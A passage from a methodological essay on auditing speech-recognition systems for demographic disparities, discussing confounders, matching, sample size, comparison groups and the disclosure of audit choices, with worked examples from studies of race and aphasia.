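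An audit can also attribute a gap to the wrong characteristic. Suppose a system's WER is 10% for Black speakers and 4% for everyone else, regardless of gender. If half the men in a dataset are Black but a tenth of the women are, the WER is 7% for men and 4.6% for women. The audit would report a gender gap of 2.4 points that is entirely due to race.

Something like this may have happened with Fair-Speech. Meta built the dataset by paying 593 people to record voice commands in their own words, in answer to prompts such as how they would search for a song (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*). Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 7.9% for men and 3.9% for women, but far more of the Black speakers' recordings came from men than from women.

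Herron and colleagues reanalysed Fair-Speech with three older models. When they compared only speakers who shared every other recorded characteristic, the gender and age gaps disappeared. Black speakers still had higher error rates than others.

However, the mix of speakers probably doesn't explain the whole gender gap. Even if men had made every recording by a Black speaker, Whisper large-v2's error rates for each ethnic group would imply a WER of about 7.6% for men and 4.0% for women. That gap of 3.6 points is smaller than the measured gap of 4.1. Black men may have had a higher WER than Black women, as in the 2020 audit. Herron and colleagues averaged over many combinations of characteristics, which could have hidden an effect limited to one combination.

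They also removed speakers whose error rates were far above average, reasoning that a few unusual individuals can distort a small group's result. This is risky in a fairness audit, because the people a system fails completely are among the most important to find. Reporting the results with and without these speakers would avoid the problem.

### How small a group can be

Dividing speakers into finer groups describes them more precisely but leaves fewer people in each group. Fair-Speech has four age bands, two genders, seven ethnic groups, three income bands and two language backgrounds. These make 336 combinations for 593 speakers, an average of fewer than two speakers per combination.

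Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers, n, that each of two groups needs:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in WER that the auditor wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation between speakers. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference that the auditor accepts. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, a 20% risk of a miss, a σ of 15 points and a δ of 10 points, the paper reports about 35 speakers per group. That is the result for a two-sided test, but the one-sided test it describes needs 28. If σ stays the same, a two-sided test needs about 141 speakers per group to detect a 5-point difference and nearly 900 to detect a 2-point difference, while Rochester had 13 speakers.

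Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Veliche and colleagues ran 21 tests to compare every pair of the seven ethnic groups. If there were no real differences, about one pair would still be significant at the 5% level. They found nine, including all six that involved Black speakers, so chance is a poor explanation. Chance could more easily explain a single significant pair.

Measures that summarise many groups in one number have a related flaw, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. Random error makes the groups' scores spread out, so a summary such as the difference between the highest and lowest score tends to be too large. Suppose a system has the same true WER for every group, and each measured WER has a standard error of 3 points. The expected difference between the highest and lowest is then:

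| Number of groups | Expected difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points |
| 7 | 8.1 points |
| 20 | 11.2 points |

Splitting the same speakers into more groups makes this worse, because each group's standard error grows. For one summary measure, the variance of the groups' scores, the excess is the average of the scores' squared standard errors, and Lum and colleagues propose subtracting it. They also correct for the extra noise that resampling adds when an auditor calculates a confidence interval. On a standard income dataset, the differences between groups were significant before these corrections but not after.

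Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups, though easier, can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. Veliche and colleagues left out non-binary speakers and people over 65 because there were too few of them. Herron and colleagues suggest merging small groups into an "other" category, which keeps the recordings in the audit but gives a result that may not describe any one of the merged groups. Merging makes more sense when there is little reason to expect the groups to differ, as with age bands of middle-aged adults, whose voices change little. If a small group is important enough to report separately, an auditor can publish its WER with the wide confidence interval and draw no conclusion from it.

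Small groups also put privacy at risk. A label such as "Native Hawaiian woman, 46 to 65, high income" may identify one person in a dataset. Mei and colleagues advise auditors to weigh the benefit of detailed groups against this risk. Auditors can infer labels from voices instead of asking speakers, but the speakers may not have agreed to this. Fair-Speech's terms also forbid users to build models that predict its labels. Herron and colleagues write that some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities, and cite a French law of 1978.

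In other places, the law is a reason to keep broad groups. Mei and colleagues note that anti-discrimination rules focus on protected categories such as race, sex and disability. A gap between voice clusters is harder to connect to those rules than a gap between racial groups, even if the gap between clusters is larger. Under one American guideline, the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate, for instance in hiring, is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

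The rule was not written for error rates, and the result of applying it to them depends on how success is defined. In the 2020 audit, the systems got roughly 65% of words right for Black speakers and 81% for white speakers, a ratio of 0.80, which just passes. If success means a usable transcript, with a WER of 0.5 or less, the rates are 77% and 98.4%, a ratio of 0.78, which fails.

### The group to compare with

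With two groups, the auditor simply compares one with the other. With more than two, the auditor must choose a standard of comparison, and the choice can turn a disadvantage into an advantage. Veliche and colleagues' results for Whisper large-v2 give these gaps in percentage points, where a plus sign means a higher WER than the standard:

| Standard of comparison | Its WER | Black | Middle Eastern or North African | White |
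|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with the lowest WER (Asian) | 3.7% | +5.8 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Majority group in the US (white) | 4.0% | +5.6 | +1.1 | 0 |
| Mean of the seven groups | 4.9% | +4.6 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Mean of all recordings | 5.6% | +3.9 | −0.5 | −1.7 |

The system appears to serve Middle Eastern or North African speakers worse than the best group but better than average. Black speakers' gap shrinks by a third from the first row to the last because their errors raise the overall mean. If a group supplies a share p of the recordings, its gap from the overall mean is (1 − p) times its gap from everyone else. Black speakers supplied 29% of the recordings, so their gap of 5.5 points from the other speakers becomes 3.9 points from the overall mean. When groups are compared with the overall mean, adding recordings from a badly served group makes the system look fairer to that group.

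*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect with five Dutch recognisers, tested on speech addressed to a machine by children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers. The small version of Whisper had the largest average gap of the five, 18.85 points, when the standard was the group with the lowest WER. With a "norm" group of adult native speakers as the standard, its average gap fell to 1.58 points, by far the smallest.

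The norm group explains most of the reversal. Its recordings were telephone conversations, on which Whisper had a WER of 54.1%, so almost any group looked well served by comparison. Positive and negative gaps also cancelled out. Non-native adults had a WER 19 points above the norm group's, and native teenagers had a WER 13.5 points below it. A small part of the difference arises because Patel and colleagues left the best group out of the first average. Including it, with a gap of zero, would lower that average to 15.1 points.

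Ležovičová (2024), in *How to measure bias in automatic speech recognition system?*, objects to norm groups on principle, because they make one kind of speech the standard for all the others. Her bachelor's thesis uses the same Dutch recordings but compares each group with the average of all the groups, by taking the logarithm of the ratio between their WERs. This avoids choosing a norm group, but it also counts an unusually low WER as bias. In Whisper's results on speech addressed to a machine, native teenagers had the lowest WER and non-native adults had the highest, but the teenagers were further from the average on her scale (0.32 compared with 0.27).

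Patel and colleagues recommend comparing each group with the one that has the lowest WER, and reporting every group's error rate separately. This suits an audit that measures how far each group is from the best service the system already provides. But the lowest of several WERs is partly luck, especially if that group is small, so using it as the standard tends to make the other groups' gaps look too large. An auditor with a specific question, such as whether Black customers get worse transcripts than white customers, should choose the comparison group before seeing the results.

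## Matching the groups

Two groups of speakers usually differ in more than the characteristic that defines them. One group may be older, come from a different region or have used worse microphones. Auditors often deal with this by matching, which means comparing only recordings that are alike in certain respects. Matching can remove a false difference between the groups or a real one, depending on what the auditor wants to know.

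### Three questions about a gap

An auditor might want to know any of three things:

1. How much worse is the service for a group, given the way its members speak?
2. How much worse is it for members of the group than for otherwise similar people?
3. How much worse is it because of pronunciation, when the words are the same?

A hospital choosing dictation software for its patients needs the answer to the first question. A regulator comparing Black and white customers of the same age and region needs the second. An engineer deciding whether to collect more recordings or more text needs the third.

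A confounder is something that differs between the groups and affects errors but is not part of what the audit is meant to measure. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 10% on digital recordings and 20% on tape, whoever is speaking. If 40% of one group's recordings are on tape and all of the other group's are digital, the groups' WERs are 14% and 10%. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the tape, so it is correct to remove it by matching the groups on recording equipment.

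A mediator is something through which group membership itself affects errors. Aphasia makes people pause, for example, and long pauses can cause errors. Suppose the WERs are:

| | Snippets with few pauses | Snippets with many pauses | Share with many pauses | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphasia | 8% | 16% | 70% | 13.6% |
| Control | 6% | 14% | 20% | 7.6% |

The overall gap is 6 points, but it falls to 2 if the auditor matches the snippets on pauses. The other 4 points arise because speakers with aphasia pause more often. These speakers get the extra errors when they use the system, so an auditor asking the first question should count those errors.

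The same characteristic can be a confounder in one audit and a mediator in another. A stroke at 60 does not change how long someone went to school, so matching on education is harmless in most audits of aphasia. But racial discrimination can affect schooling, so matching on education in an audit of race may remove part of the disparity.

For an audit of race or dialect, a reasonable set of choices would be:

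| Difference between the groups | 1. Service as the group speaks | 2. Otherwise similar speakers | 3. Pronunciation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording equipment and date | Match | Match | Match |
| Age and gender | Leave | Match | Match |
| Region | Leave | Match | Match |
| Words and grammar | Leave | Leave | Match |

"Leave" means that the sample should reflect the group as it is, even if its members are older than the other group's. Equipment also has an exception when members of a group really do own cheaper phones. The poor sound is then part of the service they get, so an auditor asking the first question should leave it in. The exception doesn't cover poor sound from a linguist's tape recorder, which isn't part of that service.

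### How the 2020 audit matched its snippets

Koenecke and colleagues asked the second question, with age and gender as the main similarities. Before matching, they had 4,445 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 4,372 from 51 white speakers. Finding exact partners is hard when several characteristics have to agree at once, so they used propensity-score matching, which reduces the characteristics to one number. It works in four steps:

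1. Fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, that predicts from a snippet's characteristics whether the speaker is Black.
2. Use the model to give every snippet a propensity score, p, its estimated probability of coming from a Black speaker.
3. Pair each snippet from one group with the unused snippet from the other group whose score is closest.
4. Discard any snippet that has no partner within a maximum distance, called the caliper.

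In this case, the model was roughly

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × age + b₂ × gender + b₃ × log(seconds) + c

Here c adjusts for the speaker's ten-year age band, so the model can fit an age pattern that isn't a straight line. The number of seconds is the snippet's length.

Koenecke and colleagues matched snippets with the R package MatchIt, using a very strict caliper of 0.001. By default, MatchIt measures calipers in standard deviations of the score. The matching kept just under half of the snippets in each group. It kept all 73 Black speakers but removed nine of the 51 white speakers.

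Two paired snippets can differ, since a short snippet from an older man could have the same score as a long one from a younger woman. But if the model is right, the characteristics even out across the groups as a whole, and in this audit the distributions of age, gender and length were closely aligned after matching. The procedure did not match men with women within either race, so the team also compared the genders using regressions that adjusted for age and snippet length. These confirmed that the difference between men and women was larger among Black speakers.

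Matching on three characteristics leaves all the others as they were. The white speakers lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States. The interviews also dated from different years, and one site used different equipment:

| Site | Speakers | Year | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | Black | 2004 | Cassette |
| Washington, DC | Black | 2016 | Digital |
| Rochester | Black | 2016 | Digital |
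| Sacramento | White | 2014 | Digital |
| Humboldt County | White | 2017 | Digital |

Koenecke and colleagues thought the differences in date and equipment were unlikely to affect their main results. They were more concerned about region, but gave two reasons to think it did not explain the gap. Error rates rose with the density of AAE features in the speech, and the two Californian sites had similar error rates even though one is a state capital and the other is rural.

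Neither reason is conclusive. Princeville had both the highest dialect density and the only cassette recordings, so poor sound could account for some of the association between density and errors. Two similar sites in California are also weak evidence of how white speakers in North Carolina would have fared. Rochester is better evidence. It is in the East, and its Black speakers had a median WER of only 0.20, so an eastern location alone does not produce a high error rate. But Rochester is far from the South, where regional accents differ more from those in California.

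### The same phrases from both groups

For the third question, Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether Black speakers had used words that were harder for the systems to recognize. They approximated each system's vocabulary by listing every word it had output at least once. These lists covered 98% to 99% of the words spoken by each group.

Black speakers' sentences were also slightly easier to predict. The language model GPT-2 had an average perplexity of 45 on their transcripts and 55 on white speakers' transcripts, and two other models showed the same pattern. This may be partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651 compared with 6,280). AAE constructions such as "he a pastor" were harder to predict, but they were too rare to make the Black speakers' average perplexity higher than the white speakers'.

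The team then looked for phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. This produced 206 matched utterances of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a". These are the WERs:

| Service | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 | 16 points | 2.3 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 | 11 points | 2.1 |
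| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 | 10 points | 2.3 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 | 6 points | 1.5 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 | 6 points | 1.9 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.10 | 10 points | 2.0 |

Koenecke and colleagues describe the racial gap on these phrases as equally large. That is true of the ratio between the groups' error rates, which was about 1.8 in the full audit, but the gap in percentage points fell from 16 to 10. The phrases consist mostly of common words and were easier for everyone, with white speakers' WER falling from 0.19 to 0.10, so we can't conclude from the 6-point drop that words and grammar caused that part of the gap.

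The test shows that a large disparity remains when the words are identical, so different word choices cannot explain all of it. It can't show how much AAE grammar adds to the disparity, because a phrase had to come from both groups to be included, and few white speakers would say "he a pastor". It also can't separate pronunciation from recording conditions, because phrases from Princeville were recorded on cassette and their matches were recorded digitally in California.

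### Differences in how the audio was collected

Researchers call this problem confounding by provenance, meaning that the groups' recordings come from different places and the way people made them affects the errors. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, looked for it in CORAAL, the archive that supplied the 2020 audit's Black speakers. They ran Whisper large-v2 on all seven parts of the archive's 2021 release. These are the WERs on the full recordings, including the interviewers:

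| Part of CORAAL | Recording | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Rochester | Digital | 13.7% |
| Valdosta, Georgia | Digital | 19.1% |
| Washington, newer part | Digital | 19.8% |
| Atlanta | Digital | 21.1% |
| Washington, older part | Tape | 22.1% |
| Lower East Side, New York | Digital, no microphone for the interviewee | 26.6% |
| Princeville | Tape | 33.2% |

(One sentence in the paper lists the sites in a different order, but the next sentence gives Princeville 33.16%, which fits the order used elsewhere.)

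The three parts with the weakest recording methods had the three highest error rates. Differences between the speakers in each place could also explain that pattern, so Li and colleagues looked for better recordings of people from Princeville. They found a documentary about the town, made with professional equipment, and took 316 utterances by Black residents from it. Whisper's WER was 29.3% on the film, compared with 56% on single utterances from the Princeville interviews. Its WER for the two sites in Georgia was 25% to 27%.

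Equipment may not account for all of the 27-point difference. The film has different speakers, who knew they were addressing an audience, and its editors probably kept the clearest passages. The film is also on YouTube, and OpenAI trained Whisper on audio from the internet, so the training data may have included it.

The two parts from Washington suggest a smaller effect. The tape recordings there had a WER only 2.3 points higher than the digital ones, although the speakers were different people.

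Princeville's speech also differs from the rest of the archive. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the transcripts from each site and tested it on the others. Princeville's transcripts were the hardest to predict for all six models trained on the other sites. Both dialect and sound quality could therefore raise Princeville's error rate, and the study cannot separate their effects.

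Li and colleagues tested no white speakers, so they did not measure how much of the racial gap comes from the recordings. We can make a rough upper estimate by assuming that equipment explains the whole difference between the film and the interviews, and that better equipment would have lowered Princeville's WER in the 2020 audit by the same proportion, from 0.38 to about 0.20. Princeville supplied 21 of the 73 Black speakers. If each speaker supplied a similar number of snippets, the average WER for all Black speakers would fall by about 5 points, and the racial gap would shrink from 16 points to 11.

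Interviewers recorded the Black speakers in Washington digitally in 2016, within two years of the Californian interviews. These speakers had a median WER of 0.31, compared with 0.18 and 0.15 at the white sites, and cassettes can't explain that difference of 13 to 16 percentage points. Differences in where the recordings came from therefore make the size of the 2020 gap less certain, but they are a poor explanation for why the gap exists. Digital recordings can still differ in microphones and rooms, and the groups still aren't matched by region.

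### Speakers from one region

The best way to deal with region is to compare speakers who share one. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, did this with recordings of long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, made under consistent conditions. These are their WERs for African American and white speakers:

| Service | African American | White | Gap |
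|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 10 points |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 10 points |
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 2 points |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | None |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

The study also included Mexican American speakers, with an average WER of 23%, and members of the Yakama Nation, with 21%.

The paper dates from 2025, but its measurements come from the first author's master's thesis, *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors from Major Commercial Automatic Speech Recognition* (Scott, 2023), and the error counts in the two works are identical. Scott ran all the systems in July and August 2022, so the results describe software only a few years newer than that in the 2020 audit.

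According to the thesis, the participants read aloud a fable and then a list of words in the frame "write ___ today". The later paper mentions only the word list. The African American and white participants read the same list, while the other two groups read a different one. The comparison between African American and white speakers therefore holds region, recording method and words roughly constant, which makes it a better test of pronunciation than the 206 phrases.

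Its weakness is the small number of speakers. The thesis had three African American and four white speakers. The later paper reports four in each group in one place but gives the thesis's figures elsewhere.

Scott and colleagues report that the differences between the ethnic groups were highly significant (p < 0.001). In a comparison of three speakers with four, a gap of about 5 points could be that significant only if the standard deviation of error rates within each group were below about 2 points. The sample-size calculation in the previous section assumed a standard deviation of 15 points. The result therefore suggests that the disparity can appear within one region, at least for some systems, but it is not a reliable estimate of the disparity's size.

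The study gives less support for its explanation of the gap. Scott and colleagues attribute it mainly to vowels, particularly pronouncing "pen" like "pin" and keeping the vowels of "caught" and "cot" distinct. But only 13 of Apple's 1,854 errors for the African American speakers coincided with either of those features or with reduced consonant clusters. Even if these features caused all 13, more than 99% of the errors would have other causes.

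Scott notes that earlier work on almost the same recordings traced at least 20% of errors to dialect features. That earlier work covered a wider range of features, included conversation as well as reading, and judged the cause of each error individually.

### Matching speakers with and without aphasia

In the aphasia audit, matching changed the gap much more than the summary of the results suggests. Mei and colleagues also used nearest-neighbour matching in MatchIt, with a caliper of 0.13. They report in the main text that matching balanced age, gender, education and race, and in the methods section they add background noise and the number of words in the snippet. Matching reduced the 6,185 snippets to 2,448, half from each group.

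They describe the results as consistent with those for the full sample. That is true of the direction, since all six services still had higher error rates for speakers with aphasia. The size changed a great deal, as the pooled WERs show:

| Service | All snippets, aphasia / control | Gap | Matched snippets, aphasia / control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 12% / 6% | 6 points | 9% / 7% | 2 points |
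| Google | 13% / 7% | 6 points | 10% / 9% | 1 point |
| OpenAI | 14% / 6% | 8 points | 11% / 8% | 3 points |
| Amazon | 16% / 8% | 8 points | 12% / 9% | 3 points |
| Microsoft | 17% / 9% | 8 points | 13% / 11% | 2 points |
| AssemblyAI | 17% / 8% | 9 points | 14% / 9% | 5 points |

The average gap fell by almost two thirds, from 7.5 points to 2.7. If the four demographic characteristics were responsible, speakers with and without aphasia who were otherwise alike would get fairly similar service.

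In a second matching in the same study, Mei and colleagues compared speakers with fluent and non-fluent aphasia to the control group, matching only on gender, race, age and education. The average WERs were 21% for non-fluent speakers, 12% for fluent speakers and 7% for control speakers, compared with 21%, 13% and 7% without matching. Matching on demographics alone left the gaps almost unchanged, which suggests that noise or word count caused most of the reduction in the first matching. Noise is an unlikely cause because its average level was nearly the same in the two groups.

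The remaining variable, word count, is a mediator. Aphasia makes it hard to produce speech, and snippets averaged 38.8 seconds for speakers with aphasia and 56.9 seconds for control speakers. Matching on word count keeps the shorter turns of control speakers and the longer turns of speakers with aphasia, which tend to come from people who are more mildly affected. The matched sample kept 34% of the snippets from people with mild anomic aphasia, 21% of those from people with Broca's aphasia and 10% of those from people with global aphasia, the most severe type. The gap measured in the matched sample therefore mostly describes people whose aphasia still allows them to speak at some length.

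Short snippets inflate averaged WER, which is one argument for matching groups on word count. Pooling the words solves this problem without discarding the people with the most severe aphasia, as matching does.

The matching also removed most of the African American speakers' recordings:

| | Snippets before | Snippets after | Share kept | Speakers before | Speakers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
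| African American | 486 | 64 | 13% | 38 | 18 |
| White | 5,571 | 2,325 | 42% | 484 | 426 |
| Other | 128 | 59 | 46% | 15 | 13 |

The likely cause is that only four of the 38 African American participants were control speakers, so most snippets from the 34 with aphasia had no close match. The estimated difference between African American and white speakers then became much less stable. In Mei and colleagues' regressions, it was 4.9 points in the full sample and 9.6 in the matched one. An auditor who matches on race to study aphasia should not use the same sample to measure racial differences.

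### Adjusting for pauses and noise

An auditor can keep all the snippets and adjust for their differences with a regression, instead of discarding some. Mei and colleagues did this and estimated the effect of aphasia at 6.6 points, while the simple gap in averaged WER was 11 points.

One of the variables they adjusted for was the share of the recording without any voice, mainly pauses. Each additional percentage point of it went with a WER 0.23 points higher. As this share was 30.4% for speakers with aphasia and 18.2% for control speakers, pauses account for about

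0.232 × (30.4 − 18.2) = 2.8 points

The 6.6-point figure excludes this part. Adding it back gives about 9.4 points, which comes closer to answering the first question, although the model also adjusts for the snippet's duration and word count.

Mei and colleagues call pauses a confounder and recommend adjusting for them when auditors want to isolate the effect of aphasia. But long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, and a patient whose pauses confuse the software still gets a bad transcript. A developer could fix this problem without changing how the system handles any particular sound. The adjusted figure is useful for the narrower question of whether the software would still do worse for people with aphasia if both groups paused equally.

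Even for that purpose, the adjustment is imperfect. A control speaker who pauses as much as someone with aphasia is unusual. They may be tired or struggling with the task, which may also make their words less clear. Comparing the two speakers could therefore make the remaining effect of aphasia look too small.

Noise is closer to an ordinary confounder in this audit, because it depends on the clinic or laboratory where the interview took place. Recordings of control speakers were slightly noisier, with an average level of 0.0048, compared with 0.0043 for speakers with aphasia. The coefficient for noise in the model is 0.073 per unit. If the averages use the same unit, the difference in noise changes the gap by far less than a tenth of a point.

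In an audit of everyday recordings, noise could be a mediator instead. Mei and colleagues cite evidence that people with lower incomes tend to live with more noise. If speech recognition makes more errors for them because their homes are loud, adjusting for noise would hide a disparity they face.

### Fixing the words or the voice

Matching and regression can account only for what someone has measured. Auditors who want firmer control can choose what people say, or even generate the voices. More control usually makes the speech less realistic:

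| Method | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Matching natural speech | Real speech from comparable people | Everyone without a partner |
| Regression on natural speech | Keeps every speaker | Depends on the model, especially where the groups barely overlap |
| Identical phrases from conversation | Same words, spoken naturally | Most of the speech, and any grammar that only one group uses |
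| Reading a fixed text | Same words for everyone, at any length | Dialect grammar, hesitation and casual pronunciation |
| Synthetic voices | Every combination of voice and text | Real speakers |

Regression is most useful when both groups contain people of every relevant kind. Otherwise, it extrapolates. With only four African American control speakers, a regression can still estimate the effect of aphasia "at equal race", but largely by assuming that aphasia adds the same number of errors for everyone.

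Reading aloud suits the third question but not the first. Someone who would normally say "She happy" will read "She is happy" if the text is written that way. Scott warns that people also speak more carefully when reading, and most of the ten pronunciation features in the thesis never occurred in the recordings. An audit of read speech will therefore probably understate the gap that speakers of a dialect face in conversation.

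Synthetic voices allow the tightest control. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, used a Google speech synthesiser to produce 28,800 clips, in which 24 voices each said the same 120 sentences in the same ten speaking styles, such as cheerful, bored and whispered. The voices covered every combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents (General American, Indian, Spanish and Mandarin). Because the sentences and styles were the same for every voice, neither can explain a difference between voices.

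The study is mostly about how speech models represent voices internally, and its tests of commercial systems measured how accurately they answered spoken questions instead of WER. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly when asked in a General American voice and 88.1% when asked in a Mandarin-accented one, a gap of 5.7 points. The gap for Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live was 4.8 points.

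A gap like this may come from the accent or from the way the synthesiser imitates it. Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the problem is not simply a Google model responding to Google's own synthetic speech, because OpenAI's model has a gap too. That is fair, but the synthesiser could still be the cause, because if it makes one accent less clear than real speakers do, every model will have trouble with that accent.

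They also compared the results with 60 hours of real conversation. Across 40 combinations of model and group, the disparities in synthetic and real speech had a rank correlation of 0.86, which is good evidence that the method puts groups in roughly the right order. Another check is weaker. A classifier trained on the synthetic voices placed real speakers within one age band of the correct one 83% of the time. If the real speakers were sorted into the same three bands, always guessing the middle band would score 100%.

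The quality control may have made the gaps too small. Shamsaie and Modarressi ran a recogniser on the clips and regenerated the 3.1% with a WER above 5%. Some of those clips were presumably faulty, but others may have had an accent that the recogniser handled badly, which is what an audit is meant to detect. The study also has no African American voices, so it cannot help explain the racial gap in the 2020 audit. To use the method for that, an auditor would first have to show that a synthesiser can reproduce AAE accurately.

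## Reporting the choices

An auditor can measure very different gaps from the same recordings, depending on the decisions described so far. Readers need to know those decisions to judge a published gap, and they need the auditor to publish results for the alternatives to see how much the decisions mattered.

### A minimum disclosure list

An auditor should publish at least the following, in the order in which the decisions arise:

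1. Audio: the archive and its version, and the place, year and equipment of each group's recordings.
2. Reference transcripts: the written convention, who transcribed, and whether they started from a machine draft.
3. Cleaning: the code and its version, the order of the rules, and whether each rule applies to the reference, the output or both.
4. Cutting and exclusions: the rule for making snippets, and how many snippets, words and speakers each exclusion removed from each group.
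5. Systems: model names, versions, settings, dates of the runs, and the treatment of files that returned no text.
6. Groups: who assigned the labels and how, the number of speakers in each group, and the comparison group.
7. Matching: the variables, the caliper, the balance before and after, and who dropped out.
8. Results: each group's WER, whether pooled or averaged, with an uncertainty that allows for many snippets coming from one speaker.

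The fifth item can matter more than all the others. In their first trial, Mei and colleagues measured a WER of 57% for Google's default model, which often returned nothing, and 79% for Microsoft's. After they switched to other models from the same companies, both error rates were similar to those of the other four services. An audit that named only "Google" and "Microsoft" could have reported either result.

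The table applies the list to the two audits.

| | Koenecke and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Archives, sites, years and equipment | Archive, but no recording dates |
| References | "Human experts", no convention named | CHAT, a convention for clinical and child speech |
| Cleaning | Rules and code | Rules in order, code, version of the normaliser |
| Cutting and exclusions | Cutting rule, some counts by group | Cutting rule, some counts by group |
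| Systems | Five companies, no versions or run dates in the article | Google and Microsoft models named, defaults for the rest, run dates, failed files |
| Groups | Race and interview site | Clinicians' diagnoses, with subtypes |
| Matching | Variables, caliper, distributions before and after | Variables, caliper, differences before and after |
| Averaging and uncertainty | Averaged WER, standard errors | Pooled and averaged WER, clustered errors in the regressions |

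The most serious omission in the earlier audit is the system versions. A company's name doesn't identify a system, because a company can use different versions of its technology in different products (Stanford News, 2020). Koenecke and colleagues do report that Apple's service transcribed audio as it arrived, while the others seemed to process a whole snippet before producing text. This may be why Apple's error rates were the highest.

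Both audits report their exclusions only in part. Koenecke and colleagues began with 108 interviews from CORAAL and 109 from California. They kept adults whose recordings had "generally good audio quality", which left 73 Black and 51 white speakers before matching. They don't say how many people the quality requirement removed from each group, although it could easily have removed more from the site that used cassettes. They do give complete counts for the five-word minimum, which removed 4 snippets from Black speakers and 25 from white speakers.

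Mei and colleagues give counts for their last round of filters, which covered missing demographic details, native language, race, duration and word count. These filters reduced the aphasia snippets from 6,039 to 4,342 (28%) and the control snippets from 2,418 to 1,843 (24%). But the team gives no count for an earlier step, which removed every snippet containing an unintelligible word and probably narrowed the gap more than any other exclusion.

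An auditor who uses matching needs to disclose both how balanced the matched groups are and how much data was lost. Mei and colleagues plot each variable's standardised mean difference (the difference between the groups' means divided by a standard deviation). After matching, all the differences were below 0.1, a common threshold for good balance. A reader who saw only the plot, and not the separate counts of speakers and snippets, would not know that matching had removed 87% of the African American participants' snippets.

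### WER-Range and WER-Set

Disclosure tells readers which convention an auditor used, but not what another would have given. Choi and colleagues therefore propose replacing the single WER with results for several conventions. For one system, one set of recordings and a set P of accepted conventions, they define:

- WER-Range = [lowest WER under any convention in P, highest WER under any convention in P]
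- WER-Set = every convention in P, paired with its WER

For version 2 of Rev AI in verbatim mode, the WER-Range is [9.81%, 17.38%]. The WER-Set is 9.81% (verbatim), 10.46% (legal) and 17.38% (non-verbatim). The set contains more information than the range, although Choi and colleagues call the two equivalent. It shows that the WER is almost the same under the verbatim and legal conventions and about 7 points higher under the non-verbatim one, which a reader who needs legal transcripts would want to know.

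A WER-Range describes how the result for one sample changes when the reference changes. It looks like a confidence interval, but a confidence interval describes how much the result might change with another sample of speakers. Adding speakers narrows a confidence interval, but it would not reduce the width of a WER-Range to zero. Each end of the range also has its own sampling error.

The range depends on which conventions the auditor includes. Without the non-verbatim references, Rev AI's range would be [9.81%, 10.46%], and the system would look almost unaffected by the choice of convention. Adding another convention can widen the range but never narrow it, so ranges from two audits are comparable only if both used the same conventions.

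A narrow range does not mean that a system is good, either. Of the seven systems that Choi and colleagues tested, CrisperWhisper had the narrowest range, [26.20%, 30.65%], because it did badly under all three conventions.

For a fairness audit, the main limitation of an overall WER-Range is that it doesn't show the gap between speaker groups. Separate ranges for each group help, but readers can't get the gap by subtracting them. For the same Rev AI system, the ranges are [4.03%, 8.76%] for control speakers, [13.92%, 26.06%] for fluent speakers and [17.53%, 30.44%] for non-fluent speakers. Subtracting the lower ends for fluent and control speakers gives 9.89 points, which isn't the gap under any convention, because one group's WER is lowest on legal references and the other's is lowest on verbatim ones. The gap is 8.21 points on legal references, 10.92 on verbatim ones and 17.30 on non-verbatim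 ones. An auditor should therefore calculate the gap under each convention first and then report the range of the gaps, which is 8.21 to 17.30 points for fluent speakers and 13.50 to 21.68 for non-fluent speakers. Publishing a WER-Set for each group lets readers do this themselves.

### Four stages, and who pays

Choi and colleagues expect the objection that several sets of references cost too much, and they propose introducing them in four stages:

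1. Label every WER with its convention, in papers, leaderboards and the documentation of systems and datasets.
2. Have people transcribe 10% to 20% of the recordings under several conventions. If the WER-Range is narrow, keep a single reference. If it is wide, go on.
3. Produce several references for speakers whose results are likely to depend on the convention, such as people with speech disorders, speakers of non-standard dialects, children and second-language speakers.
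4. Contribute these references to public archives and press funders to pay for more.

The first stage takes no extra work, and there is no good argument against it. The second needs two things that Choi and colleagues don't specify before a fairness audit can rely on it: a limit on how wide the range between the two WERs can be, and a separate test for each group. Suppose non-fluent speakers supply 5% of the words in a test set and control speakers the rest. With the Rev AI figures above, the overall WER would be 4.7% on verbatim references and 9.8% on non-verbatim ones, a width of 5 points, while the width for non-fluent speakers alone is 13 points. The subsample can also be too small to test each group, since a tenth to a fifth of the non-fluent speakers in the study's own data would be one or two people.

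Choi and colleagues separate the computing an audit needs from the human labour. An auditor runs each system once per recording, however many references there are, and scoring the output again takes very little computing. Only the transcription work grows with the number of conventions. At four to ten hours of work per hour of speech, their nine hours of recordings would take 36 to 90 hours to transcribe under one convention and 108 to 270 hours under three.

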